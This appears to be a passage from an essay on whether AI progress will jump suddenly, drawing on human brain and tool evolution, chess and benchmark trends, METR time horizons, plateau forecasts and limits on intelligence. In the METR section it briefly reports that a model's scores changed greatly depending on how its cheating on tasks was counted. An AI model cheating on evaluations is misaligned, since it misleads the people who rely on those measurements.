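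Archaeologists disagree about how sudden the acceleration was. Key lists many additions during the Acheulean: regular manufacture of bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, planned production of large flakes by about 900,000 years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000, and definite use of fire by 780,000. Wooden structures and spears had appeared by 400,000 years ago. This looks more like slow accumulation than sudden change, and because wood and bone survive so poorly, the real dates are probably earlier.

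*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the first evidence of knowledge building up over generations to between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a study of the Jaljulia site in Israel, finds signs of this buildup in hand-axes from the end of the Acheulean. It also notes that some differences between sites may arise because research groups define types of stone core differently. The evidence fits an acceleration spread over several hundred thousand years, which is abrupt compared with the previous three million years but too slow for any toolmaker to have noticed.

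### How brains grew

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies covering 233 fossils. The long-term trend is roughly

brain volume = 1,412 cm³ × e^(−0.416a)

where a is the age in millions of years. The formula gives about 370 cm³ for 3.2 million years ago, and a doubling every 1.7 million years. Within this trend, Gingerich finds two periods of growth and two of stasis, which line up fairly well with the tools:

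| Million years ago | Brain size | Stone tools |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2–2.0 | nearly steady | cores and flakes |
| 2.0–1.5 | rising | first hand-axes |
| 1.5–0.7 | nearly steady | hand-axes change little |
| 0.7–0.01 | rising | methods become much more complex |

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They analysed 285 skulls, allowing for body size, and ran each model 1,000 times to cover uncertainty about dates and family relationships. They found that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in the more recent ones. They say this contradicts the idea of short bursts separated by stasis. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also finds progressive, accelerating growth, which left humans with brains about 3.4 times as large as expected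 for a primate of their size. But *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* says that a belief in gradual change has "mesmerized" researchers since before they had a useful fossil record.

The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Gingerich follows raw brain volume along one broad lineage, while Püschel and colleagues adjust for body size and separate changes within a species from differences between species. Gingerich's boundaries are also uncertain, and the first stasis could have ended at any time between 2.3 and 1.7 million years ago.

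The disagreement matters for the argument about AI. If brains grew steadily while hand-axes stayed the same, then a gradual increase in brainpower may have had little visible effect until it passed some threshold. If brains and tools stalled and advanced together, we have less need of a threshold to explain the tools. Neither account includes a sudden leap in brain size, since even Gingerich's last period of growth took about 700,000 years. We can't count the neurons in a fossil, but among living primates the number of neurons rises roughly in line with brain volume, so the number in our ancestors' brains probably grew gradually too.

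### From chimpanzees to people

The argument for a jump starts from how similar humans and chimpanzees are. They share at least 95% of their DNA, and their brains have the same basic parts, yet humans have been to the moon while chimpanzees make simple tools from sticks and stones. If such a small biological difference can have such a large effect, AI developers might get a similar leap by roughly tripling their computing power and slightly changing the design.

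In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that brain size doesn't explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large, but evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging an early hominin's brain had been enough to make a human, he argues, the change would have taken much less time, so most of the difference must lie in how the brain works. He adds that the process did not need a hundredfold increase in brain size, which counts against the theory that each small gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware.

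His other evidence is the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. When a mutation made thinking more efficient, selection could have favored smaller brains that had the same ability and needed less food. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that extra thinking still brought substantial benefits and that better mental methods had increased the advantage of larger brains.

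But brains could also have grown because more energy became available for them. Key describes the theory that better foraging, partly with tools, gave hominins richer food, which allowed a smaller gut and freed energy for the brain. In that case a larger brain could have become worth the energy it used even if the benefit of extra thinking had stayed the same. Yudkowsky's argument shows that extra thinking was still beneficial, but not that its benefit suddenly increased.

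Comparing humans with chimpanzees also makes the change look more abrupt than it was, because all the species in between are extinct. *Homo erectus*, which probably made the first hand-axes, had a brain of intermediate size and tools well beyond any chimpanzee's. If it had survived, the change would look more like a series of steps.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's main reply is that evolution did not select chimpanzees for building technology, doing science or passing on knowledge. Ngo quotes him in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* as saying that a chimpanzee's task is "largely independent of the abilities that give humans such a huge fitness advantage". Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology without helping individuals raise more young. AI developers select for usefulness throughout, so they should find such changes early, while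 the gains are still small.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also concludes that someone breeding animals for human-like success could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains and abilities like ours but somewhat worse. This is a guess, since nobody has tried it, but it describes what a gradual path would have looked like.

Gingerich's figures give the reply some support. He estimates the typical change in brain size from one generation to the next at 0.15 standard deviations, more than a thousand times the long-term average. If every change had gone in the same direction, the whole increase would have taken about 90 generations, or a little over 2,000 years. The one-generation figure is an extrapolation from fossils, and brains could not have grown that fast, because larger brains need more food and have to fit through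 the birth canal. But the gap between the two rates suggests that most changes cancelled out and that selection for bigger brains was not strong and steady.

The reply is weaker for hominins than for chimpanzees, because tools affected hominins' survival from early on. Key cites experiments in which people with stronger grips and longer fingers used stone flakes more efficiently. A hand bone from 1.42 million years ago already has a projection that steadies the palm under the forces of toolmaking. So evolution had probably favored tool use for a very long time before toolmaking accelerated. But using a flake well is a different skill from inventing a better one, and an inventor gained little from improvements that everyone else could copy.

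Ngo gives two reasons why a jump might happen even if developers select for the right thing. One is that culture may be nearly useless until individuals can copy each other accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill reaches an average of 10 people, including the inventor, before somebody gets it wrong. At 95% the average is 20, and at 99% it is 100. A small gain in accuracy can therefore make culture far more valuable.

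A critic of this argument replied that some skills are easier to copy than others. Learners might copy fishing reliably long before they could copy house-building, so the number of skills that lasted would rise gradually even if each had its own threshold. This seems right for separate skills, but less so when one skill depends on many others, because a community that keeps losing the early skills never reaches the later ones. Developers could also measure copying accuracy directly and predict when it would reach the threshold, as Fermi's group did with the chain reaction.

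Ngo's other reason is that researchers overlook simple ideas too. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after the book *Perceptrons* criticised them in 1969. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that developers would avoid oversights comparable to evolution's. That seems too pessimistic now that thousands of well-funded researchers are looking for improvements, but they could still miss something for a few years, and computing power would keep growing in the meantime.

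### Culture and individual minds

Another reply is that much of the human advantage comes from accumulated culture. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes a "ratchet effect", in which each generation builds on earlier inventions until the culture contains things no individual could have invented alone. AI Impacts therefore suspects that language and shared innovation explain human success better than individual intelligence does. Language models already learn from an enormous store of human writing, so AI has received much of this gain and can't receive it again.

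The timing supports this reply. Gingerich finds that brains have become slightly smaller since the last ice age ended, about 12,000 years ago. Farming, writing and industry all came later, so the fastest technological progress in human history happened without any growth in brain size. A late change in the brain's wiring, which would leave no trace in a skull, is an unlikely explanation because children from foraging societies can learn modern science at school.

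Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects a related argument for a jump, which holds that evolution slowly produced a much faster process, human learning, and that training an AI will do the same. Pope answers that human abilities took off because people began to pass on what they had learned, while most of what earlier animals learned was lost when they died. AI training, on Pope's account, has no comparable loss of learning, so it can't make a similar jump by ending one.

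Those who expect a jump can answer that culture needs minds able to absorb it. Chimpanzees brought up by people don't learn physics, so something in individual brains had to change first, and that change might have been a threshold. Language models can absorb human knowledge, so AI has passed that threshold. There could be another at the point where a system can add to knowledge by itself for long periods. Human history offers little evidence about a second threshold, because people gained both abilities in the same distant period.

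It may not be possible to separate the effects of brains and culture. Key describes experiments in which people learned to make stone tools. The training changed the connections in their brains, and people who already had certain connections made better hand-axes. Over many generations, better tools would have favoured brains that were better at making tools, and those brains would have made better tools. Püschel and colleagues think their accelerating trend fits such a feedback loop, which can produce fast but continuous growth without a threshold.

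### Bursts of invention without smarter people

If culture can drive progress, it might also explain the bursts in the archaeological record. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman tested this in *Evolution in leaps* (*PNAS*, 2015) with a computer simulation of a population whose size and mental abilities never change.

At each step, every person has a tiny chance of making a "lucky leap", such as the first fishing net. Each leap makes between 1 and 20 related tools worth inventing, such as weights to sink the net, and people find these much more easily. A leap can also combine with existing tools. If people try every possibility at once and forget nothing, the expected number of tools is

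pNt + LpNt + ½u(pNt)²

where p is each person's chance of a leap per step, N is the population and t is the number of steps. L is the average number of related tools, and u is the share of combinations that prove useful. If L is 10.5 and u is 0.2, ten leaps lead to about 125 tools, and a hundred leaps lead to about 2,150.

The formula gives a smooth average, but in a single run little changes until somebody makes a leap, and then a whole set of tools follows. Losses can also be sudden, because people who forget the net also lose the tools that go with it. The model therefore produces both stasis and bursts without any change in individual intelligence.

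*Game-Changing Innovations* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016) presents a later version of the model, in which some inventions change the conditions for further invention. In the simplest case, the population reaches a plateau where it forgets tools as fast as it invents them. The number of tools at this plateau grows with the square of the population, because twice as many people make twice as many inventions and each tool is half as likely to be forgotten. An invention that improves the food supply enough to raise the population by 40% therefore almost doubles the number of tools. Writing can have a similar effect by slowing forgetting. *Greater than the sum of its parts* extends the model to several populations and finds that contact between them can also set off large bursts of invention.

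Kolodny and colleagues suggest that such changes could help explain why the main periods of the Old Stone Age became shorter, lasting about three million years, then 255,000, then 40,000. They warn that archaeologists may be wrong to treat a burst of new tools as evidence of a biological change.

The model produces bursts without smarter individuals, but real bursts may still have involved them. Its time steps don't correspond to any fixed number of years, and with other settings it produces smooth growth. Kolodny and colleagues also note that gaps in the archaeological record can make steady progress look abrupt, and they expect that genes, climate and culture all played a part. A purely cultural explanation is hard to test for the acceleration after 600,000 years ago, because brains were growing at the same time. It is much more convincing for the past 12,000 years, when brains were not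 growing.

The simulation also starts with people who can already learn from one another and keep hundreds of inventions in use. It can explain why their progress came in bursts, but not why chimpanzees, which also use tools and learn from each other, never built up a technology of their own.

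## How steady AI progress has been

Forecasters can now draw on AI's own record as well as the histories of older technologies such as ships and hand-axes. Chess programs have had ratings since 1984, and several research groups track language models closely. Most of these records show fairly steady progress. They include changes of pace and some modest jumps, but none close in size to the one made by the atomic bomb.

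### Chess and image recognition

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the Elo rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. A lead of 100 Elo points gives a player an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 382 gives 90%. No program was even ten years ahead of the trend, and the most notable step, in 2008, was about four years ahead.

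Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) points out that computers became exponentially faster for decades while chess ratings rose in a straight line, so exponential growth in the inputs brought slower growth in performance. Some readers replied that a straight line in Elo is exponential improvement. Both descriptions are defensible, because 50 extra points multiply a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33, whatever its starting rating.

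Other readers objected that the graph left out AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In its first published match, in 2017, AlphaZero beat the leading program, Stockfish, by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws. That is a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 points. At 50 points a year, AlphaZero's completely different method had put chess programs about two years ahead.

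Image recognition had a more famous breakthrough. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, and most of the field soon switched to deep learning. The winner's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4%. Its lead over the earlier trend was

(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years

Two earlier contests are too few to give a reliable trend, so the true figure could be quite different. But AI Impacts finds a lead of less than ten years whether it measures progress by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse.

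### How steady progress can overtake people suddenly

Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues in his essay "Horses" that steady progress can still take people by surprise. Engines improved for 120 years with little effect on American horses, and then 90% of the horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. His other example is chess, where he concludes that computers improved steadily but reached human level suddenly, as quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026).

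The Elo formula explains why. If a program gains 50 points a year on a grandmaster whose strength stays the same, the grandmaster's expected score changes like this:

| Years from equality | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster's score | 97% | 91% | 76% | 50% | 24% | 9% | 3% |

For a long time the grandmaster wins nearly every game, so the results hardly show the program's progress. Most of the change in the results then happens within about a decade.

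Jones's numbers are a little too dramatic, though the errors don't affect the main point. He has the grandmaster going from winning 90% of games in 2000 to losing 90% in 2010, but at 50 points a year that change takes about 15 years. His starting date also looks too late, since IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

How suddenly machines seem to pass human intelligence depends on how widely people differ in it. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that the human range is narrow compared with the range of possible minds. On their view, a steadily improving machine would take a long time to match a dull person and would then pass Einstein almost at once.

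Chess gives this argument only partial support. A beginner might have a rating of 1,000, and the best player in history reached about 2,880. A program gaining 50 points a year would take nearly 38 years to cross that range, but less than eight to go from 2,500, the rating required for the grandmaster title, to the top. The range is much narrower among professionals, the people an employer would compare with a machine, than among all players.

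Anyone who followed the Elo ratings of chess programs could have forecast years ahead that they would defeat the grandmasters. Most occupations have no such rating, so steady progress is more likely to surprise the people in them. The effect on workers can therefore be sudden even without a discontinuity in the technology.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Language models seemed at first to break this pattern. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 almost never added or subtracted three-digit numbers correctly, but accuracy rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

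Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed much of the apparent suddenness to scoring. An arithmetic test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for getting most of the digits right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, p⁵ rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When they gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose smoothly with model size. They found that over 92% of the apparent leaps in a large collection of tasks came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

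The scoring method doesn't explain every sudden jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, models performed at chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, even under a smoother scoring method, so a few abilities may have real thresholds.

All-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant. A sudden rise in exact answers can therefore be a sudden rise in usefulness, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. Smooth growth is encouraging for forecasting, because a researcher who measures the underlying skill can anticipate the sudden rise. Different tasks improve sharply at different times, so an average over many tasks rises much more evenly than the score on any one of them.

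### Many small efficiency gains or a few large ones

AI improves partly because developers use more computing power and partly because they use it more efficiently. In 2020 OpenAI researchers estimated that training a network to AlexNet's level took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed over 200 language model test results from between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

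They estimate that the transformer design gave roughly a sevenfold saving, equal to a little under two years of progress at one halving every eight months. That is a lot for one invention, but most of the total saving came from other sources.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The earlier study implied a total saving in computation of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold saving. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from the move to transformers, whose advantage over the previous design grew with the amount of computation.

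Suppose a new design is only as efficient as the old one in a small model, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. After six such increases, it needs 1/64 as much computation as the old design for the same performance. If companies make those increases over many years, the efficiency gain is spread over those years too. One large invention can therefore produce smooth progress, which fits Kwa's observation that language models showed no clear jump in accuracy when transformers were introduced.

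Past progress was smooth partly because computing power grew alongside the ideas, so this conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds. If companies already had enormous computing power when somebody found such a design, they could gain most of its advantage at once.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper assumes that AI progress will be approximately continuous. It bases this on evidence that large leaps are rare in other technologies and that AI's general performance has followed its inputs fairly closely, even when performance on particular tasks improved abruptly. The assumption matters because, if it holds, developers can test safety methods on slightly weaker systems first. The evidence supports it for the period in which computing power, data and research effort all grew steadily.

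### Task length

The most widely cited measure of current progress is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A simple calculation shows why it can grow exponentially. If a system has a constant chance e of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, then

horizon = ln 2 ÷ e ≈ 0.69 ÷ e

Halving the rate of mistakes that make an AI fail a task doubles its time horizon, the length of task it can complete. If developers keep cutting that rate by the same percentage each year, the horizon grows exponentially without any breakthrough.

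In early 2025 the best models had horizons of around 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole record, and every 131 days among models released since 2023.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double has held up better than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

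Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain part of the fast growth in 2024, but it can't explain the growth since early 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

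By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR's estimates also depended on how it counted cheating. Its time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three reliable.

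In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

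### Index scores and freelance work

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are some of the models that set records:

| Released | Model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
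| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives a later record of 166.

The main change came with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. In another analysis, it dates the change to April 2024, when growth sped up by 90%, and finds that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October.

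This was more a jump in growth rate than in level. The first reasoning model in the table, o1-mini, scored 6.6 points above the previous best, set about three months earlier. That put it roughly 11 months ahead of the trend of 6 points a year. GPT-4 made a bigger jump, scoring 13 points more than the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released three months after GPT-4. That gap equals about two years of progress at the same rate. The top score then barely rose for almost a year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that no other model has led for as long.

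Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen much more steeply. The index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

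The doubling from 21% to 41% is less of a leap than it looks, because percentages on a fixed set of tasks tend to follow an S-curve, as the grandmaster's scores do. Odds are a better guide. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the odds of success rose about 27-fold, or roughly 29% a month. The step from 21% to 41% multiplied the odds by 2.6, less than four months of progress at that pace. There are too few results to say much about the shape of the trend.

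### Tests and real work

Most of these measures favour tasks that a computer can mark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and that people who know a project well are much faster than the newcomers it uses for comparison. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

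Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is enormous. He compares METR-style forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their models perform in the companies' own work. For September 2026, he extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes, by implication) and 177 times Google's. When he compares the same models on both measures, the gap shrinks to 33-fold and 41-fold.

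Naam extrapolated the 26.7-hour figure from index scores, and critics have objected that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. His more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period for judging whether the gap is constant, which would only delay the forecasts, or growing, which would mean that the tests overstate the pace of progress.

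Other evidence supports his view of how capable models are at real work, but not his view of how fast they are improving. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But scores on the Remote Labor Index, which also uses real projects, have risen very quickly. Models can therefore be far worse at real work than their test scores suggest and still be improving fast at both.

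### Whether any 2026 model broke the trend

AI Impacts' threshold of ten years is a very demanding test for such a fast-moving field. At one doubling every 196 days, ten years of progress would multiply METR's horizon about 400,000 times, turning one hour into about 200 working years. A two-year leap would multiply it by 13, which would be a serious shock but wouldn't count as even a moderate discontinuity. For AI, it therefore makes more sense to look for jumps of a year or two.

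The main candidate for a sudden jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, places it above the company's earlier trend, with large error bars because few tests were hard enough for it. Anthropic's pace of progress increased by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on which earlier model is taken as the start of the faster period. The range is wide because there are very few data points after progress sped up.

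In November METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including data on unreleased models. Its main result, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

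In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and suggested that Mythos brought both a jump in level and a milder acceleration. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fits the points well. There is too little public data to distinguish between the two explanations.

Judging by Epoch AI's public scores, much of the change appears to have been particular to Anthropic. Anthropic's best score rose by about 14 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, and then by 23 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. The best score from any company rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5, close to its usual rate. Opus 4.5 was 3 points behind the leader when it came out, so some of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up.

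METR's time horizons don't show a clear break either. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. Doubling every 131 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early February would give 16 hours by the end of March. Mythos Preview's true horizon could be much longer, since the available tasks couldn't measure it.

Judging by the public evidence, no 2026 model put the whole field even a year ahead of its trend, though Anthropic's own progress probably sped up. The next few releases should show whether that acceleration lasts.

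### Forecasts of a plateau

People have predicted a plateau in almost every year of this record. In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and a year later OpenAI released GPT-4. In October 2023 Bill Gates told a German newspaper that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. The top score on Epoch AI's index hardly moved until the following spring, which seemed to support him, but GPT-5 eventually scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.

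In November 2024 Reuters and others reported that bigger training runs were bringing smaller gains. GPT-4.5, a very large model without the new reasoning training, came out three months later and scored 5 points lower than o1, a reasoning model released in December. The reports were largely right about bigger training runs, but the field kept advancing because reasoning training had already begun to take over. The next slowdown might need a more radical change.

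The index rose another 12 points in the ten months after August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many people and the writer Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker* what would happen if AI did not get much better.

Some people who expected a leap have been wrong too. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably strong arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Companies had greatly scaled up their training, but progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

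In early 2026, Ge and colleagues at the Wharton School made the most precise of the plateau forecasts by fitting an S-curve to METR's scores. The best time horizons were around two hours at the curve's inflection point. The curve's ceiling is twice its height at that point, so it could be only a few hours. Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, far above that ceiling. METR rejects logistic fits because tiny changes in the early data can move the ceiling enormously.

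*METR Time Horizons*, written at about the same time, made a more cautious forecast that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027 after its recent acceleration, but it did not predict a plateau. The forecast period has a year left.

In February 2026 more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the second *International AI Safety Report*. They think that by 2030 progress could plausibly continue at its recent pace, slow or level off if data or energy runs short, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. They also say that current models solve very hard problems but fail at some easy ones.

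A run of failed forecasts that an exponential trend will end doesn't prove that the next one will fail. People wrongly predict the end of every such trend many times before someone gets it right, and the correct forecast may sound no different from the others.

### How long a trend should be expected to last

Scott Alexander's reply to the plateau forecasters, in Astral Codex Ten, starts from complete ignorance. He invokes Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is t years old, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

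P = s ÷ (t + s)

He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 2 ÷ 9, or 22%, and the chance that it ends within seven is 50%.

The formula assumes the observer arrives at a random point in the trend's duration. If the trend will last T years in all, the fraction already over, t ÷ T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend ends within s more years if T is less than t + s, which means t ÷ T is greater than t ÷ (t + s). The chance of that is 1 − t ÷ (t + s), or s ÷ (t + s).

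The physicist Richard Gott used the same reasoning about the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he saw it in 1969. He gave it an even chance of lasting between another 2⅔ and 24 years, and it fell 20 years later. For a seven-year-old trend, the same method gives a range of 2⅓ to 21 more years, which is too wide for planning.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
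|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% |
| Alexander's date, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

All three dates are reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has followed one long trend since 2012 should expect that trend to continue for years, but someone who thinks the present pace began with reasoning models has much less reason to be confident that it will last.

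People also don't ask about a trend at random moments. They ask when it has become famous or seems to be faltering, and either could mean that it is nearer its end than the formula implies. Alexander says he assumes a Pareto distribution of lifetimes, which has a parameter that sets how common very long trends are. Changing this parameter from 1, the value in his formula, to 2 raises the chance of an end within two years from 22% to 40%.

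A trend can also end by speeding up. In 2022 the trend was three years old, so the formula gave a 40% chance that it would end by 2024. It did end in 2024, when it became steeper. Alexander uses the rule to argue against people who expect a slowdown, but the rule alone doesn't predict whether a trend will speed up or slow down when it ends.

The formula also leaves out everything people know about the causes of the trend. Alexander accepts this, and prefers a real model of data centres, research and money where one exists. Processor clock speeds show why he is right. By 2002 they had been rising for about thirty years, so the formula would have given only about a 6% chance that the rise would stop within two years. It stopped in 2004 because of heat and leaking current, and engineers who understood those problems were in a much better position to foresee it.

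## Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Forecasts that AI will level off often rest on the idea that intelligence has a ceiling. People use this idea to mean at least four different things:

1. Physics limits how much a machine can compute.
2. Some problems are too hard, or some events too unpredictable, for any mind.
3. Each further gain in intelligence brings a smaller practical benefit.
4. The limit lies close to the ability of the best people.

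The claims about physics, unsolvable problems and diminishing returns are all at least partly true, but machines could still get far ahead of people unless there is a limit near human level. There is little support for such a limit in general, though one may exist for particular tasks.

### Physical limits on computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

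E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If an operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses over 200,000 times Landauer's minimum. The thousand is a rough guess, but even at ten thousand bits the chip would use more than 20,000 times the minimum.

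*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) estimates the human brain's computing power at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a single H100 reaches the bottom of the range. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which on the same assumptions is between 700 and 7,000 times the minimum energy, so physics leaves a lot of room to improve on the efficiency of brains as well as chips.

AI may run into other limits first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several: the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible program, and the available training data may lack information a system needs. Any of these could cause a plateau, but it would be a ceiling on one method, just as the old limit on superconductors held only for the materials physicists had studied.

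### Hutter's upper bound

Hutter argues that intelligence has an upper bound even without any limit on computing. He and Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent π's average score in that environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score. Nobody can build it, because it needs infinite computing power, but better programs can get closer to it.

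Noughts and crosses is the simplest case of a ceiling. A child can learn to play it perfectly, and even a genius cannot play better than that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but the search is too long for any practical computer. Chess players can therefore keep improving for a very long time without reaching the ceiling.

A bounded score can also hide large practical differences. Suppose one machine gets 99% of the steps in a job right and another gets 99.9%. The scores differ by less than one point, but the second machine makes a tenth as many mistakes. The first machine finishes a 500-step job without a mistake less than 1% of the time, and the second 61% of the time. Hutter similarly argues that a tiny advantage might decide which of several agents close to the maximum survives, much as a fraction of a second decides a race.

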